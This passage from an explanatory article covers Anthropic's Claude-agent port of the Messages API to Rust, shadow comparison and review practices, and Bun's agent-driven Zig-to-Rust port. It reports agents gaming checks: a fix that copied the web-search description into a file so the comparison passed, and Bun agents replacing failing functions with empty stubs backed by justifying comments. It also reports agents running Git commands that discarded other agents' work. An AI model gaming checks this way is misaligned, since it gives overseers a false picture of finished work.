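GitHub reports that its comparisons sometimes exposed faults in the old code or the stored data, which engineers then corrected. The tap-compare guide also mentions the option of copying the bug for now and fixing it once the new system is running. This is usually safer for the Messages API. If Anthropic had improved the prompts during the move and customers had then complained about worse answers, engineers would have had to work out whether the new prompts or a mistake in the port was to blame.

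The Python service also kept changing during the months of comparison. Shadowing handles such changes better than a written specification in one way, because the specification would have to be updated for each new feature. With shadowing, a feature becomes part of the oracle as soon as it goes live in Python, and the first customer requests that use it show whether the Rust version handles it correctly.

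A new feature may have few users at first, so the comparison could miss a fault for weeks, and engineers would have to keep catching up with their colleagues' changes. Anthropic therefore added a check that required anyone who changed the Python code to deal with the Rust version as well, 日本時事新聞 reports.

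## How Claude fixed the differences and engineers judged the fixes

Anthropic had teams of Claude agents find the causes of differences between the two versions and correct the Rust code. Engineers reviewed what the agents produced.

### From a new fingerprint to an assigned agent

The live comparison continuously produced records, each with its fingerprint. According to 日本時事新聞, a program grouped these records by kind every 10 to 30 minutes. When it found a new kind, it alerted a coordinating Claude, which assigned an agent to that kind of difference. The coordinator also opened a thread for it in Slack, a workplace chat service, where engineers could follow the agent's progress.

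Grouping records takes no judgement, so an ordinary program can do it cheaply and get the same answer every time. A language model would have to read the records as text, which costs money and fills up its prompt. Because the records were grouped, if three new kinds of difference turned up in a day, the coordinator had to assign only three agents, whether the comparison had logged a thousand mismatches or ten million.

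Alerting the coordinator only to new kinds of difference also keeps two agents from working on the same bug, but it could hide a bug that returns. If an agent fixed the emoji bug in May and a later change brought it back in July, the fingerprint would be the same, so a program that stored every fingerprint would not raise an alert. To catch returning bugs, the program would have to delete each fingerprint once the fix had worked.

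Osmani writes that a developer can run dozens or hundreds of Claudes at a time with automatic checks of this sort, but only one or two without them, because the developer then has to check everything the Claudes do.

### Reproducing a difference without the customer's text

Each agent worked in an isolated environment, where a mistaken edit couldn't affect the live service. It formed a hypothesis about what caused the difference, wrote its own request to reproduce the difference, and edited the Rust code until both versions gave the same output.

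The agent had to write its own request because the records contained no customer text. For the emoji in the travel firm's tool description, its notes might look like this:

```
INVENTED NOTES
Fingerprint:  building the prompt, tool descriptions,
              Python's text is 8 bytes longer

Guess 1:      Rust leaves out blank lines
Request:      a tool description with eight blank lines
Result:       same output, so the guess is wrong

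Guess 2:      Python writes emoji as codes, Rust doesn't
Request:      a tool described as "Friendly forecasts 🙂"
Result:       Python's text is 8 bytes longer

Edit:         make Rust write the same codes
Result:       same output
```

A wrong guess wastes little time. Comparing the prompts takes less than a second because it doesn't require calling the model, although compiling the Rust code after an edit probably takes longer.

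Test speed affects the quality of an agent's work as well as how long it takes. Osmani warns that an agent runs slow tests less often and on several changes at once, so it can't easily tell which change caused a failure. When tests are unreliable, the agent learns to rerun them instead of fixing the code. A comparison of prompts should have neither problem, since building a prompt involves no random choice of tokens and the same request should produce the same prompt every time.

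Differences in how the two versions handle Claude's reply are harder to reproduce, because the agent needs a reply with the right content, such as a tool call between two pieces of ordinary text. It has to either get Claude to produce one or write an artificial one.

An agent can also write a fix that works for its own request but is too narrow. If it changed the Rust version to replace only 🙂, the last line of the notes would look the same, but a customer with a 🌧 in a tool description would still get a different prompt.

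### Approval, then live traffic again

An engineer reviewed each fix before it went into the live comparison, which then showed whether the fingerprint had disappeared. Customers never saw the Rust version's output, but reviewing first still makes sense because the Rust code was processing their private requests. A careless change could, for example, have written part of a conversation to a log.

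If a fingerprint used to appear every few seconds, engineers know within minutes whether the fix has worked. Rarer fingerprints take longer. If one appeared at random times, once an hour on average, an unfixed bug would have about a 5% chance of causing no mismatch for three hours, so three hours without a mismatch are fairly good evidence that the fix worked. But if one customer's weekly report triggered the bug, engineers would have to wait for the next report.

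The share of matching requests is a poor guide to progress early in such work. If ten independent bugs each affect 13% of requests, fixing one raises the share only from 25% to 29%. Fixing five raises it to 50%, and fixing the last one raises it from 87% to 100%. A team could fix one bug after another for weeks and see little improvement. Early on, the number of fingerprints still appearing is more informative, though one bug may produce several.

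### The missing web-search description

A fix that made the outputs match could still be wrong. In mid-May, one of the largest remaining differences involved web search, a tool that lets Claude look things up online. The travel firm writes the description of its weather tool and sends it with every request, but the description of the web-search tool came from one of Anthropic's internal services. The Rust version built prompts without that description.

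An agent proposed copying the description into files for the Rust version to read. The prompts then matched, so the fix passed the comparison. 日本時事新聞 reports that an engineer still rejected it because the Rust version had to call the internal service before launch, and Anthropic would then have had to discard the file-reading code.

In simplified form, the choice was between these two lines:

```
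INVENTED CODE
Needed for launch:   description = ask_tool_service("web_search")
Agent's shortcut:    description = read_file("web_search.txt")
```

Both lines produce the same prompt until somebody changes the description in the internal service. The first line would then use the new text, while the second would keep using the old text. During the comparison with Python, this would have caused a new mismatch. Once Python was gone, Claude would have received an outdated description with no error message. The wasted work was enough reason to reject the shortcut, but this delayed failure would have been worse.

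The agent's proposal had some merit because it would have removed a large difference at once, and engineers often use a temporary fix while they build the real one. But everyone may forget that the fix is temporary, which is more likely when the check has already passed. nikomatsakis describes agents as persistent but prone to shortcuts, finding some way to reach a goal but not always the intended one.

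Lorica cites two terms from the computer scientist Ion Stoica and colleagues. A *requirement gap* occurs when the written requirements omit part of what people want, and a *model gap* occurs when real use differs from the conditions the testers assumed. The shortcut involved both. The comparison required matching prompts but did not require the text to come from the internal service, and it passed the fix while the description in the file was still up to date.

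Anthropic concluded that its checks could show whether outputs matched but not whether a fix was fit to ship. That is true of the checks it had, but an engineer who can state an objection precisely can often turn it into another check. Here, the engineer could change the description in a test copy of the internal service and see whether the Rust version's prompt changed too, a test the shortcut would fail. The engineer mostly contributed knowledge of the launch plan, which the agent either lacked or didn't take into account.

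### How often maintainers reject code that passes its tests

One rejected fix doesn't show how common the problem is, but METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has studied it on a larger scale. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change that others can review before it is added to the project.

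The changes were solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real programming problems in open-source projects. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four experienced maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. The projects were scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and two tools for programmers, Sphinx and pytest.

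Reviewers don't always agree, and they may reject good code. The researchers therefore mixed human-written changes with the AI-written ones without telling the maintainers which were which, according to the technology site LeadDev. They then used the acceptance rate for the human changes as a baseline. To use invented figures, if the maintainers accepted 70% of the human changes and 35% of the AI ones, the adjusted rate for AI would be 35/70, or 50%. The finding that about half would fail already includes an adjustment of this kind.

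daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, a summary of the study, lists three kinds of reasons for rejection: poor code quality, damage to unrelated code, and failure to do the main job. The last two are bugs that better tests could have caught. Poor quality is closer to the web-search case, in which the code worked but would have caused trouble later.

The agents in METR's study, unlike human developers, could not revise their work after feedback, so METR does not present the result as a fixed limit on what agents can do. Anthropic's agents did get feedback from reviewers. The agents in the study also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so they were older than the Claude models available during the port. For both reasons, Anthropic's engineers probably turned down fewer than half of Claude's fixes.

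Newer models still had this problem, though. hyrax.dev's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports on a benchmark released in June 2026 by Cognition, a company that makes coding agents. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote its criteria for whether they would accept a change. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model on the hardest part of the benchmark, met those criteria on only 13.4% of tasks there. This figure isn't comparable with METR's because it covers only the hardest tasks. Many fixes in the port were presumably much easier, since the agent had working Python code to copy and could check its output exactly.

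### Turning corrections into rules

When an engineer explains to one agent why a fix is wrong, the next agent doesn't know about it. Claude's underlying model doesn't change as it works, so each new agent starts with the same abilities and learns about earlier work only from the text it receives. Anthropic passed corrections on without retraining the model by recording why engineers had rejected a fix and what the right one would have been, then having later agents read these notes.

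In June, Claude drafted a set of rules from about 60 review comments. Engineers edited the draft and added it to the project's rules. One rule was to copy exactly what Python does and never guess. With that rule in place, Claude checked the existing Rust code and found seven more places that relied on a guess, 日本時事新聞 reports.

A guess about a rare input, such as an empty system message, can survive both the tests and the live comparison. The Python service might leave that part out of the prompt, or it might include the markers with nothing between them. An agent that hasn't read the relevant Python code could easily assume the first because it seems tidier. If the assumption is wrong, no mismatch appears until a customer sends an empty system message, which may take months. Reading the code for guesses can find the fault before then.

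Some of the seven guesses may have been right, so they weren't necessarily all bugs. Claude may also have missed others, because an agent doesn't always recognise its own assumptions. Even so, the rule against guessing was an efficient use of the reviewers' time, because it gave Claude a reason to search all of the code, whereas correcting a single guess would have fixed only one line.

In *Agentic Verification*, Osmani (2026) also recommends that developers record each mistake an agent makes in shared instructions, a test, or a hook. A hook is a small program that runs automatically at a set point, such as before an agent saves a change, and can block the agent from continuing even if it has overlooked a written instruction.

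Not every rule can become a hook. A rule such as "fetch this text from the service that owns it" is clear to a person, but a program can't easily distinguish a forbidden copy from any other text in a file. The requirement to deal with the Rust code after any change to the Python code was easier to automate. Anthropic's check for it was especially useful because many of the people changing the Python service were adding features, not working on the port, and had little reason to read the port's rules. The check presumably couldn't verify that they had made the right change in Rust, so the live comparison would have to do that.

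Written rules also go out of date. "Copy Python exactly" was good advice while Anthropic was trying to match the old service. An agent still following it a year after the switch would preserve every quirk of a program that no longer handled traffic, and might reject a sensible improvement.

### Fewer human reviewers on the Claude Code team

The Claude Code team gives agents a larger share of the reviewing. Wang (2026) reports in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that Claude writes about 90% of the tool's code. The team wants to merge most changes with at most one person involved, who may be the author, as long as faults don't increase.

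A change goes through several checks on the way:

- Before the author opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests, and another agent reviews the change without seeing how the first one arrived at it.
- Several agents then look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on whether each reported bug is real. A separate review looks for security problems.
- A program estimates the risk and decides whether nobody, one person or two people must approve the change. Some parts of the code always require a person.
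- Anthropic's employees use the new version before it gradually reaches customers.

No layer has to catch every bug. If four checks each miss 30% of bugs and their misses are unrelated, only about 0.8% of bugs (0.3⁴) get past all four. If all four miss the same bugs, 30% get through, the same as with one check. The benefit of more layers therefore depends heavily on how different they are.

From June to September 2026, the number of changes the team merged more than doubled, while the share it later had to undo fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of undone changes would still have risen by a fifth (2 × 0.6 = 1.2).

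The share of undone changes is also an incomplete measure of quality. It misses faults that nobody noticed and faults that the team handled by making a further change or switching off the new feature. The figures are good evidence that the team could merge far more code without an obvious rise in faults per change, but weak evidence that the new way of reviewing caused the improvement, because they come from a before-and-after comparison over a summer in which Anthropic's models may also have improved.

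This measure would have worked much worse for the Messages API. When a button in Claude Code stops working, users complain and the team can undo the change. A sentence missing from a prompt may only make some answers slightly worse, so nobody would know to undo the change that removed it. Anthropic therefore has good reason to have engineers approve the port's fixes, even if it accepts some Claude Code changes without a reviewer.

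### Objections from other programmers

The developer paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, calls the Claude Code team's process good but objects that every AI reviewer in it is Claude. If Claude tends to overlook a certain kind of mistake when it writes code, it may also overlook it when it reviews code, so different layers of review may miss the same mistakes. In paddo's logs, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them.

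That is 57%, with a margin of error from about 43% to 70%. The objection is worth taking seriously, but the count mixes the effect of using a different model with the effect of adding a second reviewer. A fresh Claude might have found some of the same 29 bugs. To separate the two effects, someone would have to give the same 51 changes to both another Claude and another company's model. The result may also depend on which changes paddo chose to have reviewed twice, and on how thorough Claude's first review was compared with Anthropic's several layers of review.

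Osmani reports that in Anthropic's internal tests on producing structured files, having a separate grader check Claude's work against a list of criteria raised the success rate by up to 10 percentage points, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. The tests didn't involve finding bugs in code, so they don't establish how many bugs a second Claude misses.

For the port, paddo's objection matters less than for Claude Code, because the live comparison used the output of the old Python service, which doesn't share Claude's blind spots. If Claude misunderstood how Python handles emoji, the agent that wrote the code and an agent that reviewed it might make the same mistake, but the prompts from the old and new services would still differ. The objection matters more where agents checked things that the comparison couldn't, such as in the search for remaining guesses.

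An agent working from a comparison can also stop once the outputs match, whereas AI reviewers can keep finding things to object to. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review in one night, and a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. Fifty rounds might improve a change considerably, but they might also produce fifty sets of small edits, each of which could introduce a new fault.

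InfoQ's title refers to the team's claim that nobody has a complete picture of the Claude Code program. This is probably true of most large programs, including those people wrote by hand. But normally somebody understands each part, and code review helps spread that understanding. Wang counts this as the second purpose of review, alongside finding faults.

Handing the work to agents can weaken this second purpose even where it serves the first well. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes how an agent can fix a problem that a reviewer has found before the author of the change returns. This saves the author an interruption, and Osmani finds it more productive and enjoyable. But an author who sees only the corrected version may never learn what was wrong with the original.

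The engineers on the port had more chances to learn such things. They could follow each agent's attempts in Slack, and in June they edited rules drawn from about 60 of their own comments. An engineer who had worked through the web-search case would know why the Rust version has to get a piece of text from another service and where to look if that text went missing again.

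## What the measurements after the switch show

General traffic moved to the Rust version in September 2026. According to 日本時事新聞, Anthropic kept the API online and continued adding features during the move. It then reported large savings in processor time and memory, and a smaller gain in speed.

### Moving customers over

Engineers usually make a switch like this in steps. They send a small share of requests to the new version, watch for errors and delays, and raise the share if nothing goes wrong. They keep the old version running so they can return all traffic to it. The Messages API suits this method because a request normally carries the whole conversation. The travel firm's first request could go to the Rust version and its second to the Python version, and neither would need information from the other.

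Mixing the versions does make small differences in the prompt more harmful. When a conversation continues, the model can skip text it has already processed, because the service can store that work in a prompt cache. The cache is usable only up to the first token that differs. If Python and Rust wrote the emoji in the firm's tool description differently, a conversation that moved between them would lose everything stored after the emoji. The traveller would wait longer and the firm would pay more. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, reading a token from the cache cost a tenth of the normal input price until 7 October 2026 and has cost a twentieth since, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*.

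The release notes also support the statement that Anthropic didn't freeze development. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and began letting developers define new tools in a system message mid-conversation. Sonnet 5.5 followed six days later. The tool change affects how the service builds a prompt, so engineers were changing the request path in the same month that customers moved to its new version.

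### Three results with different scopes

Anthropic did not measure all of its results on the same requests:

| Measure | Change | Where Anthropic measured it | What the change amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor time per request | About 70% less | One region | 3.3 times as many requests per processor |
| Memory per request | Over 80% less | The whole service | More than 5 times as many requests in the same memory |
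| Median time to first token | About 20% less | Customers' Claude Code requests, over a shorter period | A wait of 1 second becomes 0.8 seconds |

If each request needs a fraction *r* less of a resource, the same amount of that resource can handle 1/(1 − *r*) times as many requests. A 70% cut lets it handle 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as many. The earlier rewrite of the parser alone saved 8 to 10%, which lets it handle only about 1.1 times as many.

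The formula is sensitive to rounding when the cut is large. If "about 70%" means anything from 67% to 73%, the multiplier is between 3.0 and 3.7, a range that matters when deciding how many machines to buy.

A machine can take on more requests until it runs out of either processor time or memory. If processors were the limit before the switch, some of each machine's memory will now go unused. Anthropic could rent machines with less memory or use the spare memory for larger requests. On 28 October it raised the maximum size of a request from 32 to 128 megabytes. The lower memory use may have made that easier, although Anthropic doesn't connect the two in its release notes.

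Measuring processor time in one region is reasonable, because all regions presumably run the same code. The percentage saved could still vary by region, depending on what customers send. Suppose Rust saved 60% on short requests and 80% on long ones. If each kind took half of Python's processor time in a region, the overall saving there would be 70%. If short requests took three quarters of that time, the saving would be 65%.

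The best comparison would run both versions in the same region at the same time, each on a random share of the traffic. Comparing August with October would be weaker, because customers who moved to the new models in late September may also have changed the length of their requests or the tools they used.

### Why serving Claude doesn't cost 70% less

The saving applies to the ordinary processors that run the request path, not to the accelerators, the specialised chips that run Claude itself. InfoQ (2025) reports that Anthropic's accelerators include Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs.

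If the request path's processors account for a share *c* of the cost of serving a request, the total saving is 0.7 × *c*. Serving a request becomes 3.5% cheaper if *c* is 5%, and 7% cheaper if it is 10%. These shares are illustrative, but the accelerators almost certainly cost far more than the processors around them.

A few per cent can still be a lot of money for a service this large. The saving also matters if processors are hard to get, because a shortage could leave expensive accelerators idle.

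日本時事新聞 notes that Anthropic did not say in its post whether customers' prices will change. Some prices fell that autumn. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, against $5 and $25 for Opus 5, and Anthropic halved the price of cache reads on Sonnet 5.5. The rewrite probably doesn't explain either cut, because requests to every model pass through the same request path, and a saving there would be a reason to lower prices for all of them.

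### Why the whole reply isn't 20% faster

Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the reply. It includes the service's steps before the model call and the model's work on the prompt. Rust speeds up only the service's steps.

Suppose the median wait fell from 1 second to 0.8 seconds. If the time spent in the request path shrank by 70%, as its processor use did, it went from about 0.29 seconds to 0.09 seconds. This estimate is rough because requests also spend time queuing for a free processor, and queues can shrink by much more than 70% when each request needs less work.

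After the first token, the model sets the pace. At an assumed 60 tokens per second, a new token arrives every 17 milliseconds. Even the Python service could presumably sort a token in much less time than that, so doing it faster doesn't bring the next one any sooner. Here is what a saving of 0.2 seconds would do to replies of different lengths:

| Length of reply | Before | After | Whole reply faster by |
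|---|---|---|---|
| 60 tokens, such as a short tool call | 2.0 s | 1.8 s | 10% |
| 600 tokens | 11.0 s | 10.8 s | 1.8% |
| 3,000 tokens | 51.0 s | 50.8 s | 0.4% |

These small savings add up in Claude Code, because an agent makes many short requests one after another. If it makes 200 requests for a task and saves 0.2 seconds on each, the programmer gets the result 40 seconds earlier. But the published figure is a median, which doesn't determine the total time. The median could fall by 20% while the slowest requests stayed the same or got slower, and a few very slow requests can add more time than the agent saves on the others.

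The first token may also not be part of the answer. Opus 5.5 always has thinking on, so its reply can open with working notes, and a programmer has to wait until the thinking ends for the answer.

The rest of a reply can only get faster if the accelerators produce tokens faster. Anthropic sells this separately as "fast mode", which on Claude Fable 5.2 delivers up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second at twice the normal price. At the maximum rate, the 600-token reply would take about 4.8 seconds instead of 10.8.

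Anthropic also sped up its apps shortly before the switch, and the two projects are easy to confuse. *How we made claude.ai 3x faster in two weeks* (Wang, Attard and Issac G., 2026) describes a sprint in August that cut the time to start a new Claude Code session from 0.8 to 0.3 seconds. These are 75th percentile figures, meaning that three quarters of session starts took that long or less. They measure how long the program takes to open, whereas the API result measures the wait after a request.

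### Costs and accuracy that Anthropic left out

Anthropic's account omits the hours its engineers spent on the migration, the number of tokens Claude used, the final share of matching requests, and any estimate of what the same rewrite would have cost without AI.

The engineers' hours matter because people did much of the slow part. Five engineers working full time from April to September would have put in about 25 months of labour, and thirty would have put in about 150. Either team size fits the published dates, but a company with ten engineers to spare could copy the project only if the smaller team was enough.

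Token use matters most to companies that pay for Claude. An agent sends its growing record of the task back to the model at each step, so the input adds up quickly. An agent that takes 200 steps to investigate one difference, with an average prompt of 50,000 tokens, uses 10 million input tokens. These cost $50 at Opus 5's full price, so a thousand such investigations cost $50,000. Caching would reduce the bill considerably, while failed attempts and longer prompts would raise it. On these assumptions the tokens would cost much less than the engineers, but Anthropic can run Claude at cost and may have used far more of it than an outside company would.

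The last published match rate is from April, when the Rust version built the same prompt as the Python version for about a quarter of live requests. Anthropic presumably got much closer to a full match before it moved customers over, but the number of remaining mismatches could still vary widely. If the API handled a billion requests a month, a 99.9% match rate would leave a million mismatches, and a 99.9999% rate would leave a thousand. The match rate also doesn't show how serious the mismatches are. Engineers might have knowingly accepted a harmless difference that affects many requests and missed a serious one that affects a single customer.

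Without an estimate for a rewrite by people alone, nobody can calculate how much labour Claude saved. Toub (2026) reports in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that GitHub, which moved the core of its coding assistant Copilot to 800,000 lines of Rust, considers that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. This fits Anthropic's refusal in 2024, but it doesn't provide a number either. If the realistic alternative was to keep the Python service and buy more processors, the project's cost should be compared with the cost of the processors it saved, regardless of what human programmers would have charged.

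Traffic growth makes that second comparison more favourable. Suppose the project cost ten times what it saved in its first month. It would pay for itself in ten months if traffic stayed steady, or in about five and a half if traffic kept doubling every three months.

### Outages before and after the switch

Moving to Rust without downtime means the move didn't require an outage. The API still had outages that September, as in earlier months, and Anthropic publishes notices about them on its status page.

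Pingoru's *Claude API Outage History*, an outage-tracking company's copy of these notices, lists 13 incidents that affected the API in August 2026 and six in September. It omits at least one from each month. Claude Status' official notice, *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), reports that several models returned errors for almost three hours on 24 August. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) records another incident of about three hours on 3 September. With these two included, the count fell from 14 in August to seven in September.

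This is weak evidence that the Rust version is more reliable. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 19% of the time. The decline also seems to have started before the switch, since Pingoru's figures imply roughly 18 incidents a month from mid-March to late July. And part of September's traffic may still have gone through Python.

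The notices don't show that the rewrite caused problems, either. Neither Anthropic nor the outage trackers attribute any of these incidents to the Rust version. The larger ones in September were:

| Date | What customers experienced | Published cause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Errors on several models for about three hours | None |
| 10 September | Slow replies and some timeouts for traffic entering through the US Midwest | None |
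| 15 September | Errors on Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | None |
| 22 September | Errors on Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 | Anthropic found the cause but didn't publish it |
| 29 September | Errors across the apps and the API, and failed sign-ins | None |

Three of the five incidents affected particular models. A fault in the shared request path would more often affect all models at once, so these incidents look more like problems with the servers that run the models. However, the request path also contains some code for individual models. An AI-written summary in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) attributes the errors of 3 September to a lack of capacity, because users received an error code that means "overloaded". This explanation is plausible, but it didn't come from Anthropic.

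On 29 September, people couldn't sign in, upload files or make purchases, and some messages may not have been saved, according to Claude Status. Signing in and making purchases happen outside the Messages API, so the new request path probably didn't cause that part of the outage.

The slow replies of 10 September are the best candidate for an effect of the switch, because switching one region at a time could cause them. But a network fault in the Midwest would look the same to customers. Anthropic sometimes explains such incidents. Claude Status' *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026) attributes errors in March 2026 to a network problem that disrupted communication between parts of Anthropic's system. Anthropic hasn't explained the slow replies in September.

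Similar errors continued after the switch. On 25 October, Anthropic was investigating errors on five models at once, according to Pingoru's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026).

### Faults that cause no errors

Outage records are also a poor way to find the kind of fault that a port of this service is most likely to introduce, which is a faulty prompt. This causes no error, so the status page shows no outage.

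Anthropic had a comparable problem in August and September 2025, when three infrastructure bugs made Claude's replies worse. One sent requests to the wrong servers, including 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour. Another corrupted the output on some of Google's chips, and the third came from a compiler. InfoQ quotes Anthropic's explanation that the bugs had different symptoms on different platforms, so users' reports "didn't point to any single cause".

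Complaints about changed behaviour in autumn 2026 would be even harder to trace to the port, because the models were changing too. Sonnet 5.5 rejects or changes several kinds of request that worked on its predecessor, and Claude Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October, splits the same text into more tokens. Anthropic documented these changes, but its release notes from 22 September to 9 November don't mention the move to Rust. Leaving it out makes sense if customers weren't supposed to notice anything, but it also meant that a developer whose assistant started giving odd answers had no reason to suspect the request path.

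Developers can partly test for this with their own records, because the API reports how many input tokens each request used. If the travel firm saved a July request and its token count, it can send the same request to the same model again. A different count would suggest that the service now builds a different prompt, though Anthropic might have changed it on purpose. An equal count would be weaker evidence that the prompt is the same, because different prompts can contain the same number of tokens.

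## Other large programs rewritten in Rust by AI agents

Several companies used AI agents to rewrite large programs in Rust in 2026, and some published their costs, which Anthropic did not do for the Messages API. These accounts can establish that such a rewrite is possible, but not how often the approach works.

### Bun and its memory bugs

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, and wrote it in Zig, a language in which the programmer decides when to free memory. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Claude Code runs on it.

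*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) traces many of Bun's crashes to its mix of two ways of managing memory. The JavaScript engine frees some values automatically, while Bun's own code has to free the rest exactly once. If the code frees a value too early, the program may use memory that now holds something else. Freeing it twice can crash the program, and never freeing it causes a leak, so memory use keeps growing. Rust's compiler rejects the first two mistakes in ordinary code and inserts most of the code that frees memory.

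Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to port it, doing nothing else, so the Bun team would never have done it. In May 2026 he tried the port with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 and didn't expect it to work. It took 11 days, from 3 to 14 May, with one engineer supervising.

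### How 64 Claudes divided the work

Sumner chose a literal translation that kept the structure of the Zig code and left improvements for later. The work went roughly like this:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Agents then traced how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded the results in a table for other agents to use.
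2. Claude translated three of the 1,448 files as a trial.
3. Up to 64 Claudes at a time translated the rest, at a peak of about 1,300 lines a minute. None of the code worked yet.
4. The compiler produced about 16,000 errors. A script grouped them by file, and the agents worked through the list.
5. Agents got simple commands to run, and then the tests. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days.

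The agents got in each other's way at first. Two minutes into the translation, one of them used a Git command that sets aside uncommitted work, and another used one that throws it away. Sumner banned both commands. Later, some agents removed compiler errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the agents stopped doing this within hours.

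In both cases Sumner changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand, much as Anthropic's engineers turned their review comments into rules.

### Reviewers that see only the change

For each piece of work, one Claude wrote the code, two others reviewed it and a fourth applied their corrections. Sumner calls this adversarial review. The reviewers were told to assume the change was wrong, and they didn't see the writer's reasoning, so a persuasive explanation couldn't influence them.

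One of the bugs they caught involved libuv, a C library that handles input and output. The Rust code called libuv to close a connection to another program. Libuv keeps the memory address and closes the connection a moment later. But Rust freed the memory as soon as that part of the function ended, so libuv would have used freed memory and then freed it again.

This code compiled because Rust's compiler can't check what a C library will do later. About 4% of Bun's Rust code sits in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer has to guarantee what the compiler normally checks. Most of these blocks contain a single line, such as a call into a C library. The share should fall as the team rewrites the literal translation in a more natural Rust style, but Bun will always need some unsafe code because its JavaScript engine is written in C++.

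### Sixty thousand tests that needed no porting

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript, and Bun runs them as it would run a user's program. The tests therefore don't depend on whether Bun itself is written in Zig or Rust. Sumner could use the whole suite unchanged, which prevented the kind of weakened assertions found in the Messages API port.

The suite was also far larger, running 60,624 tests with about 1.39 million checks on one version of Linux, against about 700 tests for the Messages API. Sumner merged the port only after every test passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted, and he checked by hand that the tests were really running.

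The 19 known faults that still got past the tests and the reviewers were regressions, meaning things that worked before and then broke. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, as in this simplified example:

```
SIMPLIFIED CODE
Zig:   assert(add_file(x) == expected)
Rust:  debug_assert!(add_file(x) == expected)
```

The Zig program calls `add_file` every time, but the Rust compiler removes the whole line, including the call, from the version that users receive. The file never gets added, and in some projects this broke a feature that updates web pages while a developer edits them. The feature worked in the developers' own test builds, which kept the line. A reviewer comparing the two lines would probably have approved them.

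Another regression came from a placeholder value of 64, which an agent had written where the Zig code had 2,048, meaning to return to it later. This lowered the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, fewer than some real projects had. The smaller limit also exposed an old bug copied from the Zig code, in which the program tried to write just past the end of a list. Rust's check stopped the program, whereas the old Linux and macOS versions of Bun had no such check.

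### What the port cost

Before the merge, Claude used 5.9 billion tokens of new input, 72 billion tokens of cached input and 690 million tokens of output. Sumner puts this at about $165,000 at the prices customers pay. The total fits prices of $10, $1 and $50 per million tokens:

| Tokens | Amount | Assumed price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 5.9 billion | $10 | $59,000 |
| Cached input | 72 billion | $1 | $72,000 |
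| Output | 690 million | $50 | $34,500 |

If these prices are right, only about a fifth of the bill was for writing all the code, reviews and notes, and the rest was for input.

Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* compares the $165,000 token cost to a year's base salary for one engineer at a mid-tier American company. At that salary, the three engineer-years in Sumner's estimate would have cost about $495,000, three times as much as the tokens. The comparison leaves out Sumner's own time and all the work after the merge. Gergely quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who still considers it an incredible deal because no engineer on that salary could have done the work in 11 days.

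### Claude Code on the new Bun

Claude Code switched to the Rust version on 17 June, about a month after the merge and two months before Bun's stable release. Its median start-up time on Linux fell from 517 to 464 milliseconds, and Sumner reports that otherwise "barely anyone noticed".

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, checked part of this independently. The copy of Claude Code on Willison's computer contained the version number of an unreleased version of Bun and the names of 563 Rust source files. This confirms that Anthropic was shipping the port to ordinary users. Only Anthropic could measure how few of them ran into trouble.

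A month with few problems in Claude Code is good evidence that the port worked for Claude Code, but weaker evidence that it worked for other users of Bun, because millions of copies of one program mostly use the same parts of Bun. A company that runs a web server on Bun relies on other parts and might be the first to find a fault in them.

After the port, Bun's memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes in a test that built the same project 2,000 times. The new version also handled 3 to 5% more web requests per second and, according to Sumner, fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig version. Users had had much longer to find the old bugs than the 19 new ones, so the two counts aren't directly comparable.

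The stable release came on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. Jarred, Ciro and colleagues (2026), in *Bun 1.4*, report over 2,900 fixed issues, up to 35% lower memory use and idle processor use cut to a fifth of its previous level. A Russian news item, also called *Bun 1.4* (2026), adds that Claude Code's processor load halved. But these figures cover all changes since version 1.3.0, so they can't all be attributed to the port.

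It is also hard to tell which later faults came from the port. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) lists 166 issues fixed in October but doesn't show how many the port caused. A developer's migration log, エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), describes four things that broke in the move from 1.3 to 1.4. For example, Bun now rejects loosely written configuration files that it used to accept. Some or all of these changes may be deliberate, since the release notes include a list of deliberate changes. The port would have been easier to judge if it had first been released with no other changes.

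### Objections from Zig's creator

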